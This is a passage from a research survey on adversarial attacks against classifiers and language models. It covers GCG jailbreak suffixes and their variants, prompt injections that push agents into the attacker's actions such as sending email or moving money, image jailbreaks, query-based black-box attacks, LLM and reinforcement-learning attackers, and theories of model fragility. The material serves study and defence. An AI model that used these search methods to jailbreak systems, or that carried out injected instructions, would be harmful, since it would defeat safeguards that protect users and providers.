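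Hofer and colleagues tested whether attacks transfer to much newer models. They attacked AI agents, which can send emails or move money, and counted a success only if the agent carried out the attacker's action. They took strings that had worked on the small model Qwen3-4B and tried them on seven other models. The strings succeeded in 22% to 36% of attempts on larger Qwen models, fewer than 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at most 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

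Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) report a higher success rate in *Breadth Beats Depth*, where ordinary GCG suffixes made on Llama 2 worked on 44.8% of harmful requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Part of the gap is probably due to the task, because they needed only a reply that a classifier judged harmful, whereas an agent has to make the right tool call with the right details. The evidence suggests that some strings found on small open models transfer to some commercial models, but not that they will generally work on the strongest ones.

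### Variants of GCG

Researchers have published many descendants of GCG. Most keep its basic loop and change one part.

Some variants change the objective, because a model can produce the chosen opening and then refuse anyway or continue with something harmless. *TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds penalties for both outcomes and also changes how the search ranks tokens. It succeeded on every request tested on Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 54% for GCG. An earlier variant, I-GCG, also reached 100% in the same comparison, so this test can no longer separate the strongest methods.

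Other attacks change where the search starts. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) describes Checkpoint-GCG, which uses copies of a model saved at successive stages of its defence training. The search begins on an early copy with weaker defences, and the string it finds becomes the starting point for the next copy. Against a version of Llama-3-8B trained to resist prompt injection, a string found this way worked 75.3% of the time on the first attempt, while standard GCG never worked. Developers can use this method to audit their own defences, but outsiders usually don't have the saved copies it needs.

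The position of the added tokens also affects how often the attack succeeds, but the direction of the effect varies between models. When Eddoubi and colleagues optimised strings to go before the request instead of after it, success rose from 45% to 60% of requests on Qwen2.5-7B but fell from 94% to 71% on Mistral-7B.

GCG refines one suffix throughout its search, so it discards candidates that look slightly worse at one step but might have led to better ones. Xiao and colleagues' method runs many short searches and continues only the promising ones. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, this raised the success rate of a single suffix used for many requests from 43.7% to 78.7%, and the searches took less time.

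The last group of methods is meant to avoid swapping tokens. In a continuous relaxation, each position holds a weighted mixture of tokens, so the search can follow the gradient smoothly and select one token per position at the end. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) introduces a version called Soft-GCG, designed to run faster than GCG and perform about as well.

This relaxation can fail because a mixture with a low loss may contain no token that has a low loss on its own. In the film-review example, a mixture of 68% "story" and 32% "popcorn" sits at almost exactly 1, where the loss is zero. Replacing the mixture with "story", the token with the larger weight, raises the loss to 0.49. GBDA used the same kind of relaxation, and it never produced an exact target sentence in the tests that Zou and colleagues ran in 2023.

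### Why these attacks are less dependable than attacks on images

Repeated gradient steps push an ordinary image classifier to a chosen wrong label almost every time, but GCG's results vary far more. Najmuldeen and Mousavi found that GCG succeeded on 28% of requests to Llama-3-8B (*Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*, 2026). *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) reports a 0% success rate for GCG on a Llama-3-8B model, with a limit of one hour of computing.

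*The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) also reports much lower success on the largest model. GCG succeeded on 62.6% of requests for a model with half a billion weights, 39.9% for one with a billion, and 4.0% for OpenAI's open model with 20 billion. Tan and colleagues suggest that larger models have more irregular losses, which are harder to search. But different developers trained the three models in different ways, so size may not be the cause.

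One reason for the poor results is that the gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, while swapping a token is a large change. Hofer and colleagues tested the gradient's contribution by replacing its shortlist with randomly chosen tokens and keeping the rest of GCG unchanged. On Qwen3-4B, the random version succeeded in about 33% of attempts and the gradient version in about 25%. In this setting, the attack succeeded because it tested candidates on the model, and the gradient added little or nothing.

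Another reason is that the chosen opening is only a proxy for what the attacker wants. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that GCG got two Qwen2.5 models to comply, but on unrelated subjects such as Marvel characters and fitness tips, with average harmfulness scores below 0.05. Restating the request in the target is supposed to prevent this, but evidently did not here.

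A lower loss does not guarantee a more useful suffix either. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports tests of suffixes optimised for one request on other requests. Those that still had a high loss, which GCG would count as failures, worked on the other requests 71.3% of the time, compared with 51.3% for all suffixes. The suggested explanation is that a long search overfits the suffix to the exact wording of one request, making it less useful on others. Zou and colleagues had seen a similar effect between models. As their search went on, the loss kept falling, but transfer to other models eventually got worse.

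In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) examined models' internals to find out why some suffixes work on many requests and others on few. Chat software inserts a few fixed markers between the user's message and the reply. The more universal suffixes more strongly influenced how the model processed those markers, and therefore how it began its answer. The token-forcing loss does not measure this influence directly.

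Researchers can make a similar mistake when they count successes. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) follows Zou and colleagues in counting an attack as successful if the reply contains none of a list of phrases, mostly apologies and refusals, so a reply about fitness tips would count. Tan and colleagues compared phrase matching with a stricter test, in which another language model judged whether the reply was harmful. On their smallest model, the success rate was 93.3% with phrase matching and 62.6% with the judge. Success rates from 2023 and 2024 need particular care because many rely on phrase matching alone.

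The strings themselves are a third weakness. GCG does not favour ordinary language, so its suffixes usually look like gibberish. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) notes that simple checks can easily detect the ungrammatical triggers of earlier work. A common check measures perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. An altered photograph can look normal to a person, but a line of random-looking tokens stands out to both people and programs. Strings can also stop working on the way to the model, because the same characters may divide into different tokens when software turns tokens into text and back again.

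Attackers can make the text more readable, but this narrows the search. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* uses a second model to generate plausible wording. It tests the attack against perplexity filters and separate models that screen for harmful text, but not against the rate limits, monitoring and human review that a commercial service may add.

### Models that also accept images

Many chatbots now accept pictures, so attackers can adjust pixels again. In the open models that Carlini and colleagues studied in 2023, an image network turns the picture into embeddings, which the language model processes alongside the text embeddings. The image embeddings don't have to match any word, and every step from pixel to output is smooth, so the attacker can follow the gradient as with an image classifier. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives the attacker 150,528 numbers to adjust, compared with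 perhaps 20 tokens in a suffix.

Carlini and colleagues used projected gradient descent to minimise the same kind of loss as for text, the improbability of a chosen harmful opening. They started from random images and set no real limit on the size of the change. The attack succeeded every time on all four models they tested, and the changes it needed were small, with an average L2 size between 0.86 and 3.91 depending on the model.

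Some of these models were built on Vicuna, and attacks using images succeeded against them every time, whereas the text searches had failed against Vicuna at least 92% of the time. Those text searches were weaker methods that predated GCG, so the gap would be smaller today. Carlini and colleagues also counted a reply as toxic if it contained a chosen word, which is easier to achieve than getting useful help with something dangerous. The image attack also required white-box access.

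The more recent *GhostPrompt* (2026) describes a search that combines both kinds of input to find a text suffix that keeps working when the picture beside it changes. The program first alters the pixels, by projected gradient steps, to make the current suffix fail as badly as possible. It then improves the suffix against that worst case, using a continuous relaxation of the tokens, and repeats. A suffix that survives the worst picture the program can find is less likely to depend on any particular picture. The random views in the search for the altered turtle served a similar purpose.

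## How do attackers search when they cannot compute gradients?

An attacker who cannot compute gradients can still try an input, look at the result and adjust. Nasr and colleagues describe most adaptive attacks on language models as a four-step loop. The attacker proposes candidate inputs, scores them by how close they come to the behaviour the attacker wants, selects the best, and updates the search.

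Gradient methods are one case of this loop. GCG uses gradients to propose token swaps, runs the model to score them, keeps the best, and recalculates the gradients. Projected gradient descent proposes only one candidate per round, so it needs no selection step. In both methods the gradient only helps to decide what to try next, so random changes, a second language model or a person can replace it. Nasr and colleagues used all of these approaches against the twelve defences they tested. They generally recommend gradient-free attacks for language models, because gradient attacks on text are still unreliable.

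The attacker does need some kind of score, and its quality depends on how much information the target returns.

### Surrogate models

Attackers can train a second model, called a surrogate, whose gradients they can compute. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) did this in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. Their target was a handwritten-digit classifier, hosted by the company MetaMind, that returned only a label for each picture. They wrote 100 digits on a laptop trackpad, collected the classifier's labels, and trained a surrogate on the results. For each picture, they then worked out which small change would most affect the surrogate's answer, made a new picture with that change, and had the target label it. Each round doubled the collection, which reached 6,400 pictures after six rounds. Surrogates trained on pictures made by adding random noise instead failed to learn.

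The finished surrogate labelled only 67% of ordinary test digits correctly, while MetaMind's classifier was about 95% accurate. Yet when Papernot and colleagues used the surrogate to alter 10,000 digits with the fast gradient sign method, MetaMind's classifier got 78.72% of them wrong. A second surrogate, whose training began with 150 digits from a standard test set, raised the error rate to 84.24%. The changes were large, at up to 0.3 per pixel, though people could still read the digits. A surrogate used this way doesn't have to be accurate, but its gradients have to resemble the target's.

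This attack never uses the scores, so hiding them doesn't stop it. However, the attack is less reliable. In a separate test of nine surrogate designs, between 43% and 76% of the altered digits fooled the target, depending on the surrogate. The best surrogate had the same design as the target.

The surrogate can be a different type of model from the target. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports attacks on classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google after only 800 label queries each. Amazon's classifier mislabelled 96.19% of the altered inputs and Google's mislabelled 88.94%. These attacks counted any wrong label as a success. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues point out that transfer is less reliable when the attacker wants a specific wrong label.

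### Estimating slopes from queries

If the target returns scores, an attacker can estimate its slopes directly. Take a picture of two pixels, both at 0.50, and a classifier whose scores give a loss of 0.40. The attacker moves one pixel at a time up and down by 0.01 and sends each version to the classifier:

| Pixel changed | Loss at 0.51 | Loss at 0.49 | Estimated slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.430 | 0.370 | 0.060 ÷ 0.02 = +3 |
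| Second | 0.395 | 0.405 | −0.010 ÷ 0.02 = −0.5 |

The attacker now has a gradient from four queries. The attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.12, and so darkens the first pixel and brightens the second by that amount. If the slopes stay the same, the loss falls by 0.36 + 0.06 = 0.42, to −0.02, and the label flips.

However, the number of queries needed grows with the number of pixels. *ZOO* (2017), which introduced a well-known attack of this kind, gives the example of a 299-by-299-pixel colour picture, which contains 268,203 numbers. A single gradient therefore takes 536,406 queries, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients. At the $2.40 per thousand queries that one image-recognition company charged in 2018, each gradient would have cost nearly $1,300. The ZOO attack reduces the number of queries by updating a small batch of pixels at a time, starting with those that matter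 most.

Ilyas and colleagues found a method that needs fewer queries because it changes every pixel at once. The program adds a random pattern to one copy of the picture, subtracts it from another, and compares the two scores. The estimated gradient shifts towards the pattern if adding it helped more, and away from it if subtracting it helped more. Averaging over many patterns gives a rough gradient, which the program uses for projected gradient descent. Many of the slopes will be wrong, but as with predicted gradients, the estimate can still be good enough. The median attack took 11,550 queries, about a forty-sixth of the number needed to estimate one full gradient pixel by pixel.

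### Searching with only a label

Many services return less than a full set of scores. When Ilyas and colleagues wrote, Google's Cloud Vision service gave scores for only a few top labels, and Google Photos gave labels without any scores. They tested how much this hurts an attacker who wants a particular wrong label, allowing changes of up to 0.05 per pixel:

| What the classifier returns | Success rate (share of pictures) | Median queries |
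|---|---|---|
| Scores for all labels | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

If the model returns only the top label's score, an attacker who starts from the original picture can't see the score for the target label. The attacker instead starts from a picture that belongs to the target class and blends in the original step by step, adjusting the pixels so that the target label stays on top. Ilyas and colleagues used this approach to attack Cloud Vision.

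When the classifier returns no scores, the attack program can estimate a substitute by adding random noise to the current picture many times and counting how often the classifier still gives the wanted label. If it gives that label to 80 of 100 noisy copies of one picture and 60 of 100 copies of another, the first picture is probably further inside the region that the classifier gives that label. Each estimate takes many queries, so the attack needs more than 200 times as many queries in total as it does with full scores.

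*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced the boundary attack, which needs only the model's predicted label, without any scores. It starts from a picture that is already misclassified, however different from the original. At each step, the attack makes a small random change, shifts the picture slightly towards the original, and keeps the result only if the label is still wrong. The picture moves along the boundary between two labels until it looks almost like the original. The attack also worked on two commercial classifiers from the company Clarifai.

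Later methods get more information from each label. *ADBA* (2024) compares two possible patterns of change without measuring exactly how large each must be to flip the label. It applies both at the same size, and if only one fools the model, that one is better. Improvements like this help explain NIST's figure of under 1,000 queries for recent attacks. In 2018, attacks needed far more queries when scores were hidden, but hiding them offers much less protection now.

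### Random search over text

Tokens can't be changed by small amounts, so attackers replace whole tokens and check the effect. Some services return the probabilities of possible next tokens, which lets an attacker compute the loss that GCG uses (how improbable a chosen opening of the reply is) without seeing the weights. The simplest search changes a few tokens at random and keeps the change if the loss falls. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko et al., 2024) combined such a search with a handwritten template and reported success on every test request for several models of the time, including Llama-2-Chat and GPT-3.5.

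Later work suggests that attackers lose little by giving up gradients here. Hofer and colleagues tested GCG with random proposals, and they also cite RAILS, a gradient-free local search that matches gradient-based jailbreaking.

A provider can stop this kind of search by returning only text. The attacker then mostly gets refusals and can't tell from them which prompts came closer to working.

### Language models as attackers

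A second language model can propose better candidates than random changes do, and a third can supply the missing score. In PAIR, published in 2023, an attacker model writes a prompt, reads the target's reply, and revises the prompt over several rounds. TAP, published later that year, explores several lines of revision at once. In each round, the attacker model writes variations of every surviving prompt and the target responds to them. An evaluator model then grades the responses, and the program keeps only the best prompts. Both methods produce ordinary readable text, unlike GCG's suffixes.

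Hofer and colleagues adapted TAP to prompt injection, with GPT-5 as the attacker and GPT-5-mini as the evaluator. The evaluator graded each response from 1 to 10, so an agent that showed some sign of following the injected instruction scored higher than one that ignored it. Using versions of the attacks meant to work across many tasks, TAP succeeded in 45.2% of attempts on the small model Qwen3-4B, compared with 24.1% for GCG, which had full access to the model's weights. TAP was also about nine times as fast, at 2.4 hours per run.

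GPT-5 was much harder to attack. TAP succeeded in only 4.7% of attempts, although for 30% of the tasks at least one of four separate searches succeeded. The quality of the attacker model mattered greatly. With GPT-5-mini as the attacker, success rates fell to 10.7% on Qwen3-4B and 0.4% on GPT-5.

The evaluator often marked failed attacks as successful. Of the attacks it marked as successful, only 52.3% actually worked on Qwen3-4B, and only 29.4% on GPT-5. A search guided by such grades uses many of its attempts on prompts that look promising but don't work.

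Attacker models may also refuse to help. When GPT-5-mini was the attacker, about 47% of the final outputs were initially refusals of some kind, and changes to the set-up cut this to about 23%. Some outputs were correctly formatted injections that warned the target it was under attack. In Latent Space's *Red-Teaming after Mythos*, a 2026 interview, Zico Kolter of the security company Gray Swan called frontier models "extremely bad" at automated red-teaming for this reason. He said good attackers need specialised training because larger models aren't automatically better at the job.

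### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

TAP's attacker model keeps the same weights, so it retains nothing from a search against one target once the search ends. Reinforcement learning updates the weights. The attacker model writes a group of prompts for a task, the program gives each prompt a reward of 1 if it works and 0 if it fails, and training makes prompts like the successful ones more likely. After training on many tasks, the model can write attacks for tasks it was not trained on.

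Training of this kind depends on comparing successes with failures. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, give the probability that a group of K prompts contains at least one of each, where s is the chance that a single prompt works:

1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K

The two subtracted terms are the chance that every prompt fails and the chance that every prompt works. With groups of ten, about 65% of groups are useful if each prompt has a 10% chance of success, but only 1% are useful if that chance is 0.1%. If the attacker never succeeds, no groups are useful and training can't begin. This happened when Yin and colleagues used two existing methods to train a small attacker model, Qwen3-4B, directly against OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra. Both methods ended with a success rate of zero.

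The solution was to train the attacker on a series of increasingly robust targets, so that it always had some successes to learn from. The steps between targets couldn't be too large. When one intermediate model was left out, the final attacker's success rate within ten attempts against GPT-5.6-Terra fell from 45.0% to 1.6%. The table gives the finished attacker's results on AgentDyn, a set of 560 prompt-injection tests in simulated environments. Of the models listed, only the first two were targets in training.

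| Target | Success per attempt | Tests with a success in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 69.6% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 18.3% | 45.0% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 71.4% | 95.4% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 21.4% | 47.3% |
| Muse-Spark-1.2 | 14.2% | 35.5% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 7.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini-3.6-flash | 6.6% | 21.8% |

A fixed attack from the benchmark never succeeded on the five models that were not used in training, so testing with that attack alone would have made all five look secure. The attacker also worked on a different benchmark, AgentDojo, though less well, succeeding within ten attempts on 29.9% of tests against GPT-5.6-Terra.

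Attacks succeed less often against the newest models in a different kind of test, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures jailbreaks that seek help with chemical weapons. In November 2026 it reported that a single attempt had a 5.7% chance of success against Google's Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, a 1.4% chance per attempt would give an attacker about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts, but a model that blocks one attempt will often block similar ones. Gray Swan draws its attacks from public competitions, so these figures do not show how well either model would resist an attacker trained against it.

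### Do attacks transfer?

Surrogates are useful only if attacks made on them transfer to the target, and the evidence for transfer is strongest between closely related models. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) reports that suffixes made on a Qwen model with half a billion weights also worked on the larger Qwen3-8B. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied the common case in which a company fine-tunes a public model for its own product. GCG attacks made on the public model transferred to its fine-tuned versions much better than attacks made on unrelated models did. But *Snare* (2026) found that suffixes transferred poorly between a base model and versions adapted with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged.

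How well image attacks transfer between models depends a lot on what the attack has to achieve. In *When Do Universal Image Jailbreaks Transfer Between Vision-Language Models?* (2024), Schaeffer and colleagues optimised images to jailbreak more than 40 open models that accept images. The images worked on the models they were made for but almost never on others, except between nearly identical models. Early attacks on image classifiers transferred more successfully, probably because making a model misread a picture is much easier than making it produce harmful text.

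More recent results fit that explanation, since attacks that only change what a model reports seeing do transfer to some extent. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) compares several of them on commercial models. One method, M-Attack-v2, succeeded on 39.5% of pictures for GPT-4o but only 5.5% for the newer GPT-5.4. Newer models weren't always more resistant, though. The rate was 21.5% for Claude 4.6 and 23.5% for Claude 4.7. These figures also depend on how closely the model's answer must match the attacker's target. In *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026), success rates fall as the required match gets stricter, and many approach zero at the strictest settings.

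Transfer also depends on which model an attack first worked on. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, collected successful attacks from a public competition and replayed 2,679 of them on 15 models. People wrote these attacks, so the results show how attacks transfer without an optimiser. The 44 that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the others. Those that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Contestants could reuse attacks across models, which may have inflated the rates but doesn't readily explain why they differ so much by direction. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), which used an automated evolutionary search, likewise found that attacks on weaker models don't necessarily work on stronger ones.

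This makes small open models poor surrogates for the strongest commercial ones, which fits the near-total failure of Qwen3-4B's GCG strings on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a September 2026 interview with Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, mentions jailbreaks found on small open models that "transferred straight to frontier systems". The episode summary names no models or success rates. Fredrikson co-wrote the 2023 study that introduced GCG, and his remark could describe its results on GPT-3.5, so it isn't strong evidence about the models of 2026. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview with Adam Gleave of the safety organisation FAR.AI, attributes the weakening of transfer from open models to companies' increasingly different training methods, and says that searches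 that query the target have replaced it.

An attacker who queries a commercial model leaves a record that the model's provider can inspect, but the resulting attack may be used against a different provider. Yin and colleagues trained an attacker model on OpenAI's models, and it also worked on models from Google, Meta and DeepSeek that it had not queried in training.

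## Why are well-trained models so easy to fool?

Researchers disagree about why a classifier that labels almost every ordinary picture correctly fails on slightly altered ones. Gorton and Lewis (2025) wrote in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that no explanation had won wide acceptance. The main proposed causes are the nearly linear arithmetic inside networks, fragile patterns in the training data, the geometry of high-dimensional space, a shortage of training examples, and the way networks pack many features into few numbers.

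### Linearity

The attack on the 10,000-input classifier worked because many tiny changes added up. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks have the same weakness because engineers deliberately build them from nearly linear parts to make them easier to train. Earlier guesses had blamed extreme nonlinearity.

Linearity explains why even the simplest classifiers are vulnerable and why a single step along the gradient so often works, but it doesn't explain everything. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, point out that some adversarial examples lie where the model is far from linear, and that less linear classifiers have not proved more robust. *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021) cites work showing that large sums over many inputs are neither necessary nor sufficient for adversarial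 images.

Linearity also doesn't explain why training produces weights that an attacker can exploit. A classifier that relied on a few large, dependable differences between classes would be much harder to fool with tiny changes to its input.

### Useful but fragile patterns

Ilyas and colleagues trace the problem to the training data. In their terms, a feature is any number computed from a picture, such as a measure of how furry it looks. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does after an attacker makes the worst change the budget allows. Some features are useful but not robust. For example, a faint texture might help tell cats from dogs across thousands of photographs, but an attacker could reverse it without anybody noticing. Training rewards a model for using any pattern that improves accuracy, including patterns people can't see.

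They tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes:

1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. Choose a new label for each training picture, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog.
3. Alter the picture slightly, so that the classifier gives it the new label.
4. Save the altered picture with the new label. To a person, it is still a dog, and the label looks wrong.
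5. Train a fresh classifier on these pictures alone.
6. Test the fresh classifier on ordinary pictures with their correct labels.

| Training data for the fresh classifier | Accuracy on ordinary pictures |
|---|---|
| Original pictures, correct labels | 95.3% |
| Altered pictures, new labels chosen at random | 63.3% |
| Altered pictures, new labels chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% |

Guessing would score 10%. The last row is the most informative because the labels follow a fixed rule. Every dog might be labelled "cat", for example, so everything a person can see in the training pictures points to the wrong answer. A classifier that learned only visible patterns would call ordinary dogs cats and score close to zero. The fresh classifier got 43.7% right, so it must have learned from the tiny alterations, and these must contain patterns that help to identify real cats.

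The result with random labels is weaker evidence because, as Goh (2019) showed in *Robust Feature Leakage*, the alterations can also carry faint traces of robust features. A linear classifier that used only robust features reached 23.5% accuracy after training on the randomly labelled pictures. After training on the pictures labelled by the fixed rule, it reached only 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, so leakage doesn't explain the fixed-rule result.

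In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training pictures to keep mainly the features that a robust classifier used. A classifier trained in the ordinary way on these pictures had good accuracy on normal pictures and under attack. The vulnerability therefore depends on the data as well as the training method.

Some adversarial examples don't use such patterns. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, searched for changes that fooled one classifier but not ten others trained for the same task. These attacks fooled their target 98.6% of the time but a newly trained classifier only 0.8% of the time, whereas ordinary projected gradient descent fooled the new classifier 52.1% of the time. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with these attacks, the fresh classifier got 2.5% of ordinary pictures right, because it had learned the visible patterns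 with their wrong labels.

Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. If some do, fixing a model's other flaws will not make it robust. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes the two kinds and calls Nakkiran's kind "adversarial bugs".

### The geometry of high-dimensional space

A different argument starts from the mistakes a model already makes. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained a network to tell whether a point, given as a list of 500 numbers, lies on a sphere of radius 1 or 1.3. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million new ones. Yet an attack that searched only along the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from randomly chosen points, whereas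 the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

In many dimensions, almost all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, wherever one draws the equator. Suppose that all of a classifier's errors sit together around one pole. To cover even 1% of the surface, the region of errors has to stretch nearly to the equator, which puts it close to most other points. Gilmer and colleagues proved that for any classifier on this task, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

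z ÷ √n

Here n is the number of dimensions, and z is the number of standard deviations above the mean beyond which the share of a bell curve's area equals the error rate. For an error rate of 1%, z is 2.33, so in 500 dimensions the maximum distance is about 0.10. For an error rate of one in a million, z is 4.75 and the maximum distance is about 0.21. Making 10,000 times fewer errors only doubles the maximum distance.

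Real images may not behave like points on a sphere. Handwritten digits, for instance, vary mostly along a few directions. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors covering 1% of digits. The average L2 distance from a digit to the nearest error was 6.59, compared with 1.3 for a real network with an error rate of 0.7%. The geometry of the digits would therefore allow errors about five times as far away as the real network's.

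Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, did not assume that the model makes any errors on ordinary pictures. They considered any classifier that gives a label to every possible picture, and any class whose label covers at most half of those pictures. For a picture drawn at random from that class, they derived a minimum probability that the classifier either mislabels it or changes its label after some change of L2 size ε. In the form given by *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), this minimum is

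1 − U × e^(−πε²) ÷ (2πε)

U measures how tightly the class's pictures cluster. It equals 1 if they are spread evenly over all possible combinations of pixels, and is higher if they bunch together. With U = 1 and ε = 1, the minimum is 99.3%. In a picture of 10,000 pixels, a change of size ε = 1 could be as little as 0.01 per pixel.

But photographs are far from evenly spread, since neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours. Suppose each pixel in a class only takes values in one half of the brightness range. U is then 2 to the power of 10,000, and the formula guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 47, which is equivalent to changing every pixel by 0.47. The theorem is still true, but anyone would notice such a large change.

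Shafahi and colleagues also tested whether having more pixels in itself makes classifiers easier to fool. They enlarged pictures of digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, and proved that this does not change the best achievable robustness relative to the size of the picture. Ordinarily trained classifiers still became much easier to fool on the enlarged digits, so the training was the cause. They then compared the enlarged digits, which have 3,136 numbers per picture, with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072. The photograph classifier was far more vulnerable. They concluded that the complexity of the pictures matters more than their dimension, and that nobody knows the distribution of real images well enough to calculate the limit on robustness for them.

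### Too little data

Robustness may also require more training examples than accuracy does. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) studies two classes that each form a bell-shaped cloud of points around its own centre. In this set-up, one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier. The number needed for a robust one grows at least with the square root of the number of values in each input, according to the summary in *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023).

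The gap arises because a classifier built from one example gets many of its weights wrong. On ordinary inputs, these errors mostly cancel. An attacker can make them add up by changing each feature of an input in the direction that does the most harm given its weight. More examples make the weights more accurate, so the attacker has less error to exploit.

Nakkiran uses a simple task to show how flawed data can make a network fragile. The network had to tell all-black pictures from all-white ones, with a little noise in the pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. A classifier for this task can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But a network trained on 10,000 examples until it fitted nearly all of them, including the wrong labels, switched its answer on almost every test picture after changes of 0.01 per pixel. The same network had been robust after one pass through the data, before it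 memorised the wrong labels.

However, a shortage of data doesn't explain the relabelling experiment, because accidental quirks of one training set shouldn't help a new classifier recognise ordinary pictures.

Computing power could be another obstacle. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) argues that a robust classifier might exist, and the data might be enough to identify it, but finding it takes an impractical amount of computation.

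### Does robustness cost accuracy?

A shortage of data is not always the whole problem. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a toy task in which even unlimited data does not help.

Each input in the task contains one strong signal, either +1 or −1, which matches the correct label 95% of the time. It also contains many weak signals, say 10,000, each of which is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, shifted by 0.03 towards the correct label. One weak signal is almost useless alone, but averaging all 10,000 reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.01 and leaves the shift at 0.03. The average points to the correct label 99.9% of the time.

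An attacker who can change every signal by up to 0.06 can turn each shift of 0.03 towards the correct label into a shift of 0.03 away from it, while barely affecting the strong signal.

| What the classifier uses | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak signals | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Strong signal only | 95% | 95% |

Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can be highly accurate both on ordinary inputs and under attack. If its error rate on ordinary inputs is δ, its accuracy under attack is at most 19δ. A classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs can therefore be at most 19% accurate under attack.

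Their experiments on real images showed a similar pattern. Training on attacks improved ordinary accuracy when examples were scarce, most clearly for handwritten digits, but reduced it when they were plentiful. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier found that training on attacks cut one network's ordinary error rate on digits from 0.94% to 0.84%.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects to the toy model because its attacker can change the correct answer. If the strong signal happens to be wrong and the attacker reverses the weak ones, all the evidence in the input favours the other class, so a good classifier should change its label. This attack doesn't count if an adversarial example has to keep its true class. Ilyas and colleagues describe similar tasks where a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier does exist, but ordinary training fails to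 find it.

People recognise objects accurately and tiny changes don't fool them, which might seem to contradict the idea of a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Tsipras and colleagues answer that models beat people on some benchmarks, perhaps because the models use fragile patterns that people ignore. The trade-off seems real for models that get part of their accuracy from such patterns, but nobody has shown that it is unavoidable for natural images.

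Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, measure this trade-off by splitting the error rate under attack into ordinary errors and correct answers that an attacker can overturn. If a model mislabels 5% of pictures and an attacker can overturn its correct answers on another 40%, its error rate under attack is 45%. A developer might accept a few more ordinary errors to reduce that 40%.

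### Superposition

Gorton and Lewis looked for a cause inside the network. A layer that produces 500 numbers can represent 500 features without overlap by giving each its own direction. In superposition, the layer represents many more features by letting their directions overlap slightly. The overlap usually does little harm because only a few features are active in any one picture.

Suppose one feature overlaps by 0.05 with each of 200 others. If five of those are active at a strength of 1, they add at most 0.25 to its reading, and the network can learn to ignore anything below 0.3. An attacker who activates all 200 at a strength of 0.1 adds 200 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 1, which is above that threshold, so the network responds as if the feature were there.

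Gorton and Lewis trained toy networks to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and varied how often each feature appeared. Rarer features led to more superposition, and networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, although vulnerability dipped when the features settled into opposite pairs. Training the toy networks on attacks reduced superposition.

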